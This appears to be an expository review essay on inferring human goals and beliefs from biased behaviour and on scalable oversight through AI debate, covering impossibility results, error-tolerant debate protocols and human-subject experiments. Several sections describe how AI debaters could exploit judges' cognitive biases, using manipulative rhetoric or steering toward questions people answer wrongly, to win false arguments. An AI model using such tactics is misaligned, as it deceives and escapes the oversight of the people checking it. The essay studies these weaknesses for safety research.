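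When many hypotheses fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the goal. Any pair that fits is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The account based on habit is hardly any longer than that description, because it adds only a blank goal and an instruction to ignore it. In another short account, the person is rewarded for doing exactly what they do.

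Favoring simple explanations does not even distinguish a goal from its opposite. Someone who pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and pursues it backwards, and reversing both the goal and the way it is pursued makes the program that describes the person barely longer. A machine that chose the wrong explanation would work against the person.

A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than the one based on habit, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose the sensible account is 50 bits longer. A prior that halves with each extra bit would give the habit account about 10^15 times as much weight, and no data could change that ratio, because both fit perfectly.

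Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last part of the argument is informal. Nobody can measure the length of the right account without having it. The length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the right account very short, though it would not be a very natural one.

People often agree about what somebody wanted and where that person went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn by observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough to infer the rest from data.

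How someone reaches a decision may also reveal what they want. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker, either because she wants his money and expects to win, or because she wants to flatter him and expects to lose. Her algorithm would reveal her motive if it estimated her chances from the cards in one case and from Bob's confident manner in the other. But an observer would first have to know what each variable in the algorithm stood for, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled program.

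Christiano knew about this difficulty when he deferred to other methods. Shah and colleagues credit him with pointing out in 2015 that behaviour always has alternative explanations, even with infinite data.

### Learning biases and goals together

Shah and colleagues tested two ways around the impossibility result. Both assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that developers know what the person wanted in some of the tasks, while the other assumes that the person plans almost perfectly.

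The subjects were simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly and one looked only a few steps ahead. Two overvalued immediate rewards, but only one of them anticipated that it would keep doing so. One was overconfident that its moves would work, and another was underconfident. Each also had a version that chose more randomly between options of similar value, making twelve agents in all.

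The researchers used a neural network as the planner. When some goals were known, they trained it on 7,000 examples with goals and then used it to infer the goals in 1,000 others. When none were known, they first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the goals together to fit 8,000 examples. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred goals and measuring the reward earned as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows averages of their results.

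| Method | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learns the biases, some goals known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learns the biases, starting from perfect planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network learns the biases with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
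| Exact calculation, assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The better fixed assumption averaged 80%, and learning the biases raised the average to between 86% and 90%. The gain came mostly from not having to know in advance whether an agent was noisy. On agents without noise, learning did no better than assuming perfect planning. But on two noisy agents that overvalued immediate rewards, knowing some of the goals raised the score from about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption to almost 99%.

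Shah told Filan that, without a starting assumption, the result was about as good as pursuing a goal chosen at random. This is what one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed overall because the network planned poorly. For the perfect agent, replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score from 87% to 98%. They concluded that the loss from poor planning far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. The table supports this conclusion for agents without noise, even biased ones. For noisy agents, the exact calculation did badly because it assumed there was no noise.

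The assumption that people plan the same way everywhere is also strong. Shah and colleagues expect it to hold for variations on one task, but think people probably have different biases in different tasks. Assuming that developers know some of people's goals may be more realistic than it sounds. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of the prize, so if people maximise expected value, developers know that two tickets are worth twice as much to them as one.

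### Mistakes that reveal more

A biased person can be a better source of information than a rational one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic with one of four possible goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Identifying the goal with certainty would give log 4, or 1.39 nats, of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the goal, so watching them gave only 0.004 nats. A short-sighted driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and watching them gave 0.70 nats.

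Random mistakes can also help show how much better one option is than another, as they do in comparisons between texts. If people err less often when the difference is large, their error rate indicates its size, whereas choices made without error give only the order.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. Every kind except a distorted view of gains and losses made behaviour more informative than a rational agent's at one or more strengths. These comparisons used the most informative strength of each bias, so they show that biases can help, but not that real people's biases usually do.

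The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, the results could be worse than making no inference. For example, if two goals are equally likely, ignoring the agent's behaviour leaves the true goal with a probability of 50%, a log loss of 0.7 nats. A wrong model that gives the true goal only 1% has a log loss of 4.6 nats.

The model did not have to be exact. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did assuming one model of short-sightedness when the agent followed another. These tests were all in simulation, and Chan and colleagues explain that they could not run them on people because nobody has independent access to what a person really wants.

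### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

No model of people will be exact, and Hong and colleagues proved that even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and their goal determines whether they prefer high or low numbers. This person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range next to 1, and the only observed choice is 1. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that they prefer high numbers. The range can be so narrow that the model is almost perfect on average, but the algorithm still gets the goal wrong because the only choice it observes falls in that range.

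Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived, and they also proved a reassuring result. Under certain conditions:

(error in the inferred goal)² ≤ (2/c) × KL

Here KL measures how far the person's real behaviour departs from the model, and c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the goal moves away from the best-fitting one. With plenty of data, the inferred goal fits better than the true goal by at most the KL divergence per observation. If the two goals are a distance r apart, the true goal fits worse by at least (c/2) × r² per observation, so r² can be at most 2/c times the divergence.

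If the divergence is 0.01 nats and c is 1, the inferred goal is off by at most about 0.14. If c is 0.001, the limit is about 4.5, which may be too large to rule anything out. The condition also requires that once an action becomes less attractive as the goal changes, it never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple grid that violates this requirement, because moving up is best for low and high values of a reward but not for those in between.

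The researchers then tested real behaviour, using ten people who played a spacecraft-landing game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. They trained a network to imitate these players, then moved the algorithm's model in steps from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred goal fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could cause a huge error in the goal. However, the goal was only the position of the landing pad, a single number between 0 and 1.

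Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting goal, which real problems rarely have, and use a misleading measure of the distance between goals. By that measure, a goal under which option A is worth 0.01 and option B is worth 0 is very close to one with those values swapped, even though the two goals rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare goals by how they rank possible behaviours, and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred goal.

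Some errors in modelling how people choose actions are harmless. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a Boltzmann model with the wrong β still ranks all possible behaviours correctly. If developers only want to find the best behaviour, the model also works for a large class of people who don't fit it, as long as they have some chance of taking every action and are most likely to take the best ones.

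In their earlier paper, Skalse and Abate found that none of the three standard models is robust to errors about how much people discount the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes. Suppose someone values anything that arrives tomorrow at half its worth, and is indifferent between a coffee now, worth 10, and a dinner tomorrow, worth 20. An algorithm that assumes they discount by only 10% will infer that the dinner is worth about 11. If it later has to choose between that dinner and a film worth 15, both available immediately, it will wrongly choose the film.

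### From goals to priors

These results concern goals, and applying them to priors is an inference. But the two problems have the same form, because a reported probability depends on a belief and a way of reporting it, just as behaviour depends on a goal and a planner. In Costello and Watts's noise account, for example, the average report depends on both the belief and d, the chance of misreading a memory, so an average report of 14% could come from different beliefs, depending on d.

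| Belief | Chance of misreading (d) | Average report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14% | 0% | 14% |
| 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 86% | 100% | 14% |

The last row corresponds to the person who has the opposite goal and acts against it. Preferring the simplest explanation would favour the first row, in which people report exactly what they believe, but that would mean taking the oracle's answers at face value.

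If a person's underlying beliefs are coherent and the noise account is right, developers can calculate d from how far the sum of the person's separate reports for the parts of a whole exceeds their report for the whole. But someone with incoherent beliefs who reported them perfectly could give the same answers, so the calculation depends on assuming that people's beliefs are coherent. To infer people's goals, Shah and colleagues similarly assumed that people plan well.

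A small error in the model of reporting can also change the inferred prior a lot, especially for improbable texts. Suppose a labeller's reports average 5.1%. If d is 5%, the underlying belief is 0.11%, but if d is 4%, it is 1.2%. That one-point difference in d changes the prior by a factor of about 11, or 2.4 nats. A wrong β is also more serious for priors than for goals, because IRL may need only the order of the options, while a search over texts also needs the right scale.

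Priors are easier to correct than goals in one important respect, because developers can sometimes check whether a claim was true, whereas nobody can look up what a person really wanted. Developers can therefore use questions with known answers in the way that Shah and colleagues used known goals. If 10% of the claims that labellers rate as 14% likely turn out to be true, developers can replace 14% with 10% without finding out whether the labellers held a wrong belief or misreported it. Christiano's scheme may not have to separate these two errors, since it needs a reasonable prior, not necessarily the one the person actually holds. Developers would still need to separate them to fix the error at its source, because clearer questions could improve a report but would not correct a false belief.

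This kind of correction also assumes that people make the same errors on new questions as on old ones. Shah and colleagues needed the same assumption about planning, but doubted that it held across tasks. When nobody can check the answers, as with whether a model is reporting what it knows, developers have to assume that people make the same errors as they do on questions with answers that can be checked.

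## Can a procedure tolerate human errors that nobody has located?

Correcting people's errors requires knowing what the errors are. The alternative is to keep treating the person as an oracle, accept that some answers will be wrong, and design a procedure that reaches the right conclusion anyway. Christiano's plan for going beyond the human prior is a step toward such a procedure, because it tries to ask people questions they can answer well.

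### What assistance can correct

Christiano proposed training both Prior(Z) and f on judgements that people make with help from amplification or debate. This could remove mistakes that people recognise once someone points them out, such as the conjunction fallacy. Assistants can also find forgotten passages, multiply small probabilities and supply facts that the labeller lacks.

The plan inherits any mistake the person would still make after hearing both sides, because every argument ends in a human judgement. A labeller who expects all named causes to be strong will expect this on small questions too. Amplification can also carry a mistake from one round to the next.

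In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people to test whether debate overcomes mistaken beliefs. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

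The general belief has to change to produce a good prior, so Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. The judges' accuracy on that statement rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was not statistically significant.

Debaters can also exploit people's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches had extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early impressions. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side accused the real culprit. No technique had a significant effect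 by itself. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure does not measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric, although training would also select for whatever sways the judge.

### An oracle that is sometimes wrong

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving tries to state how much human error a procedure could tolerate. He models the person as a random function H, which takes a question and gives a probability for each possible answer. If 80% of labellers would call a photograph a husky, H gives "husky" a probability of 80%.

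A procedure M consults H, typically by breaking a large question into a tree of smaller ones and asking people the questions at the ends of the branches. Irving assumes that running M in full would give a safe answer but take too much work. Debate makes it practical by checking only part of the tree.

For M to be safe, it has to cope with both noise and systematic error. Repeating a question reduces only the noise, so M has to get round systematic error by reaching the conclusion through different questions. Irving thought this was a lot to ask of M. Developers are more likely to have a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones. He therefore added an assumption about people:

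H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

Here μ describes how often each question comes up. If there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, people may be completely wrong about up to 100 of them, and nobody has to know which ones.

### Letting one debater overwrite answers

Suppose Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Irving's rule lets Bob choose a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ and replace the human answer to any of them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that survives every change Bob is allowed to make.

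This protects the judge against false statements. Suppose Alice finds questions that people answer wrongly in her favour. If the assumption holds, people's wrong answers make up at most ε of μ in total, so Bob can replace them with the right ones, and Alice loses. Bob needs to know where the errors are, but the developers don't.

This protection makes true statements harder to defend, because Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. An honest Alice needs an argument that survives both Bob's changes and people's own mistakes, which together could affect up to 2ε of μ.

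For example, suppose Alice claims that "husky" means a kind of dog and not a kind of picture. She offers three lines of argument, each of which needs a "yes" to two questions:

- Do breed clubs register huskies? Do they register only dogs?
- Do people feed huskies? Do people feed only animals?
- Are the other labels in D kinds of dog? Do labels in one set usually name things of the same kind?

M accepts the claim if at least two of the lines hold. People answer "yes" to all six questions. μ contains 100 equally likely questions, including these six. If ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite one answer.

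| Alice's argument | Answers Bob has to overwrite |
| --- | --- |
| The first line alone | 1 |
| Any two of the three lines | 2 |
| Any two of the three lines, if two lines share a question | 1 |

Only the second argument still holds. The third fails because one overwritten answer breaks two lines at once, just as a flaw in a shared theory can undermine many safety papers. The second would also fail if people had already answered one of the six questions incorrectly, since Bob could then break another line and leave only one intact.

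Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down. Irving would represent it with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, made after Bob has seen the statement under debate. Developers can ask Cliff whether he would reject the human answer to any question, resetting him each time so that he cannot base a reply on earlier ones. Before Alice and Bob debate, the developers sample questions from μ and check that Cliff does not reject too many of the human answers.

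Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance. Building him up gradually during the debate might help, but the same question can appear in several parts of the tree, and Irving did not know how to keep the rejections within the limit. Irving was also unsure what the rule would achieve if the debaters had limited computing power. Bob could then overwrite only sets of questions he can describe efficiently, so he might be unable to correct errors that follow no simple pattern.

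### Debaters who look for the errors

The main weakness is the choice of μ. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters end up asking them. Debaters may steer towards questions that people get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is little evidence of a low error rate in debates.

Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and a debater can steer the argument towards any of 100 final questions. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that people will answer at least one of those questions wrongly. With 500 to choose from, the chance is over 99%. Searching many questions for one that people get wrong is the same kind of selection as searching many texts for one that people overrate. The model also covers manipulative wording, because the same question in different words counts as a different question.

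Developers can record the questions that trained debaters ask, so they know the distribution of these questions better than the ordinary one. They would still have to assume or measure how often people answer these questions wrongly, and the distribution may shift each time they train the debaters further.

Irving hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when the debaters' questions differ too much from ordinary ones. He compared this to using Newtonian physics before anyone had a replacement. Physicists knew the speeds and energies at which they had tested the theory, so they could have declined to answer questions outside that range. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, doubted that anyone could specify where human judgement is reliable. He thought that an AI system that relied on Newtonian physics for every physics question would be in serious trouble if it had adversaries.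 Irving accepted that declining questions would limit what the system could do, and that this could be fatal in a contest that only the better theory could win, but he thought the real world might not be such a contest.

### How large is ε, and what survives it?

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving first replied that some answers become more accurate with more effort, for instance when a team of experts has more time. Developers who know μ could then compare ordinary answers with the experts' answers. If 300 random answers all matched, developers could be 95% confident that ordinary people and the experts disagree on less than 1% of questions. However, this comparison misses any mistake that both groups make.

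Irving's second reply was to have developers raise ε until the procedure stopped making progress on the tasks they cared about, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this was not a great option, but expected to need it for many safety settings. The resulting ε is the largest error rate the procedure can tolerate while still making progress. People's actual error rate may be higher, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

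Dai also asked which arguments could survive. He imagined replacing the person with an oracle for the halting problem and debating whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on that program, so Bob could overwrite all of the relevant ones. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

The husky argument has the same problem. It survived because μ contained only 100 questions. If μ contained a billion equally likely questions, an ε of 0.1% would let Bob overwrite a million answers, more than enough to cover the six that Alice's argument uses. Irving's reply did not address this objection, which looks more serious than the first. Taken literally, the rule favours arguments that draw on a large share of μ, such as a claim supported by a broad random survey. Restricting μ to questions about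 dogs would help Alice, but people would then have to be right about nearly all of those questions. A low error rate over all questions would not guarantee this, because the errors could all be in one subject.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

Work on debate had already used human judgement as an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that people can check a long computation by answering a fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. The debaters predict what a person would say, and a person answers only when the judge consults the oracle.

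In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and a person checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the computation itself takes, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the debaters predict human answers accurately and can write the argument out in full, so that people could in principle have checked all of it. It shows that the debate gives the result people would have reached by checking every step, so it reproduces any mistake they would have made.

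Another version allows human answers to vary. In one example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a study flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

This version requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than K × δ. With a K of 2, an error of one percentage point in every answer shifts the result by less than two points. Unlike Irving's assumption, which covers large errors on a few questions, this condition covers small errors on every question. If an answer changes from certainly right to certainly wrong, its probability moves by 100 points, so with a K of 1 or more the condition offers no protection. Brown-Cohen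 and colleagues left open whether debate could work with a judge who is wrong about some questions.

The number of human answers needed does not depend on the length of the computation, but it can be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million answers. The researchers' computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

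Doubly-efficient debate requires someone to write out the whole argument. Earlier protocols avoided this by splitting a claim into parts and debating only one, but a dishonest debater could hide a flaw where neither side could find it. For example, a quick test can show that a number is not prime, even when finding its factors would take too long. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and say of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten statements is false, but neither knows which.

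*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which the prover's opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. The estimator gives each part of the prover's argument a probability of being true. If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each one 90%. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until a person judges the last part, and the prover gets little reward unless it can identify real errors in the probabilities.

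The researchers prove that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, using computation comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win if it knows the answers to all the parts and its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each part's answer changes with probability at most p, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × p.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Then ρ is 4, so a 5% doubt about each study creates at most a 20% doubt about the claim. An argument that needs ten statements to all be true has a ρ of 10. Unstable arguments lose even when they are true, so the protocol gives up some correct conclusions for safety. An early preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

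The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, this is 1/4,096. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains below this amount, and the bound on its computation grows with the square of the precision, which adds a factor of about 17 million. The proof also treats the person's final answer as correct. Stability favours arguments that a few mistakes would not overturn, but it does not ensure that the final answer is right.

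Of the 2026 work, *How to Avoid Debate* comes closest to Irving's assumption. It uses one AI system instead of two and requires the result of a computation to stay the same if any small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers. If ε is 1%, for example, 460 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one false answer when the system has falsified more than 1% of them. The protocols also need steps to stop the system from changing its answers after it learns which ones the judge will check.

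In this proof, ε is a fraction of the answers used in the computation, not of all the questions in some μ, so Bob's trick of overwriting every relevant answer would exceed the limit. If people get no more than that fraction wrong, the result is also the one that correct answers would give. The paper suggests making computations robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, though neither corrects a mistake that everyone shares.

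*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human checks. It shows that, with all-powerful debaters, a judge can check a computation of a million logical steps by reading about 23 bits of the transcript. This assumes that the judge reads each bit correctly. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 21%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) depends on how sensitive an argument is, using a measure closely related to ρ. Its protocol catches a wrong answer with probability ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that probability is 1 in 1,024.

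### Checking that increases confidence

People's errors may be most common where an AI system is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first said how probable each answer was. They then saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

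GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with GPT-4. On the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, their average confidence in its answer rose after they read it and again after they did their research. The rise was smaller than for right answers, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

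A careful researcher can also become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 20% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should raise the probability that GPT-4 is right from 75% to 78%, and someone who finds one should lower it to 43%. Across the wrong answers, though, the log odds that GPT-4 is right should fall by about 0.14 nats on average. Evidence that people weigh correctly does not, on average, raise the log odds of something false, so an average rise suggests that participants misjudged the evidence. Several said they concluded that GPT-4 was right because they had found nothing to contradict it.

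Twelve questions are a small sample, and some may have been unusually misleading. The help was also poor, since experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on these items would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, the model alone scored 75%, people who could talk to it scored 69%, and those who also saw a short argument for each answer scored 73%.

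Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people using a language model did better than unaided people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The researchers suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy can raise scores today, but it provides no oversight once the model knows more than the person about every question.

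These experiments used lay judges and simple forms of help, and Recchia and colleagues say we can learn little about stronger methods from their results. Carro and colleagues' judges improved after longer debates, in which they saw arguments for both answers without knowing which one the AI favoured. But a person who defers to the system they are checking repeats its errors.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for experiments on whether systematic error can be reduced by weighting people's answers by their confidence, pooling the answers, letting people discuss them, or giving people more time. It also raises the question of whether people ignore AI assistants or follow them too closely. In early evidence on pooling from Carro and colleagues, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of group judgement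 significantly helped AI judges. This is a concern for imitative generalisation, which relies on networks to stand in for people.

The agenda also calls for trials of prover–estimator debate with human participants. Because developers may be unable to prove that a protocol is stable, it also calls for tests of whether small disturbances change the protocol's result. Neither would directly measure how often people are wrong about the questions that trained debaters choose. To estimate that, developers could train debaters on problems with known answers until the debaters stop getting better at winning, then count how often people answer their final questions wrongly.
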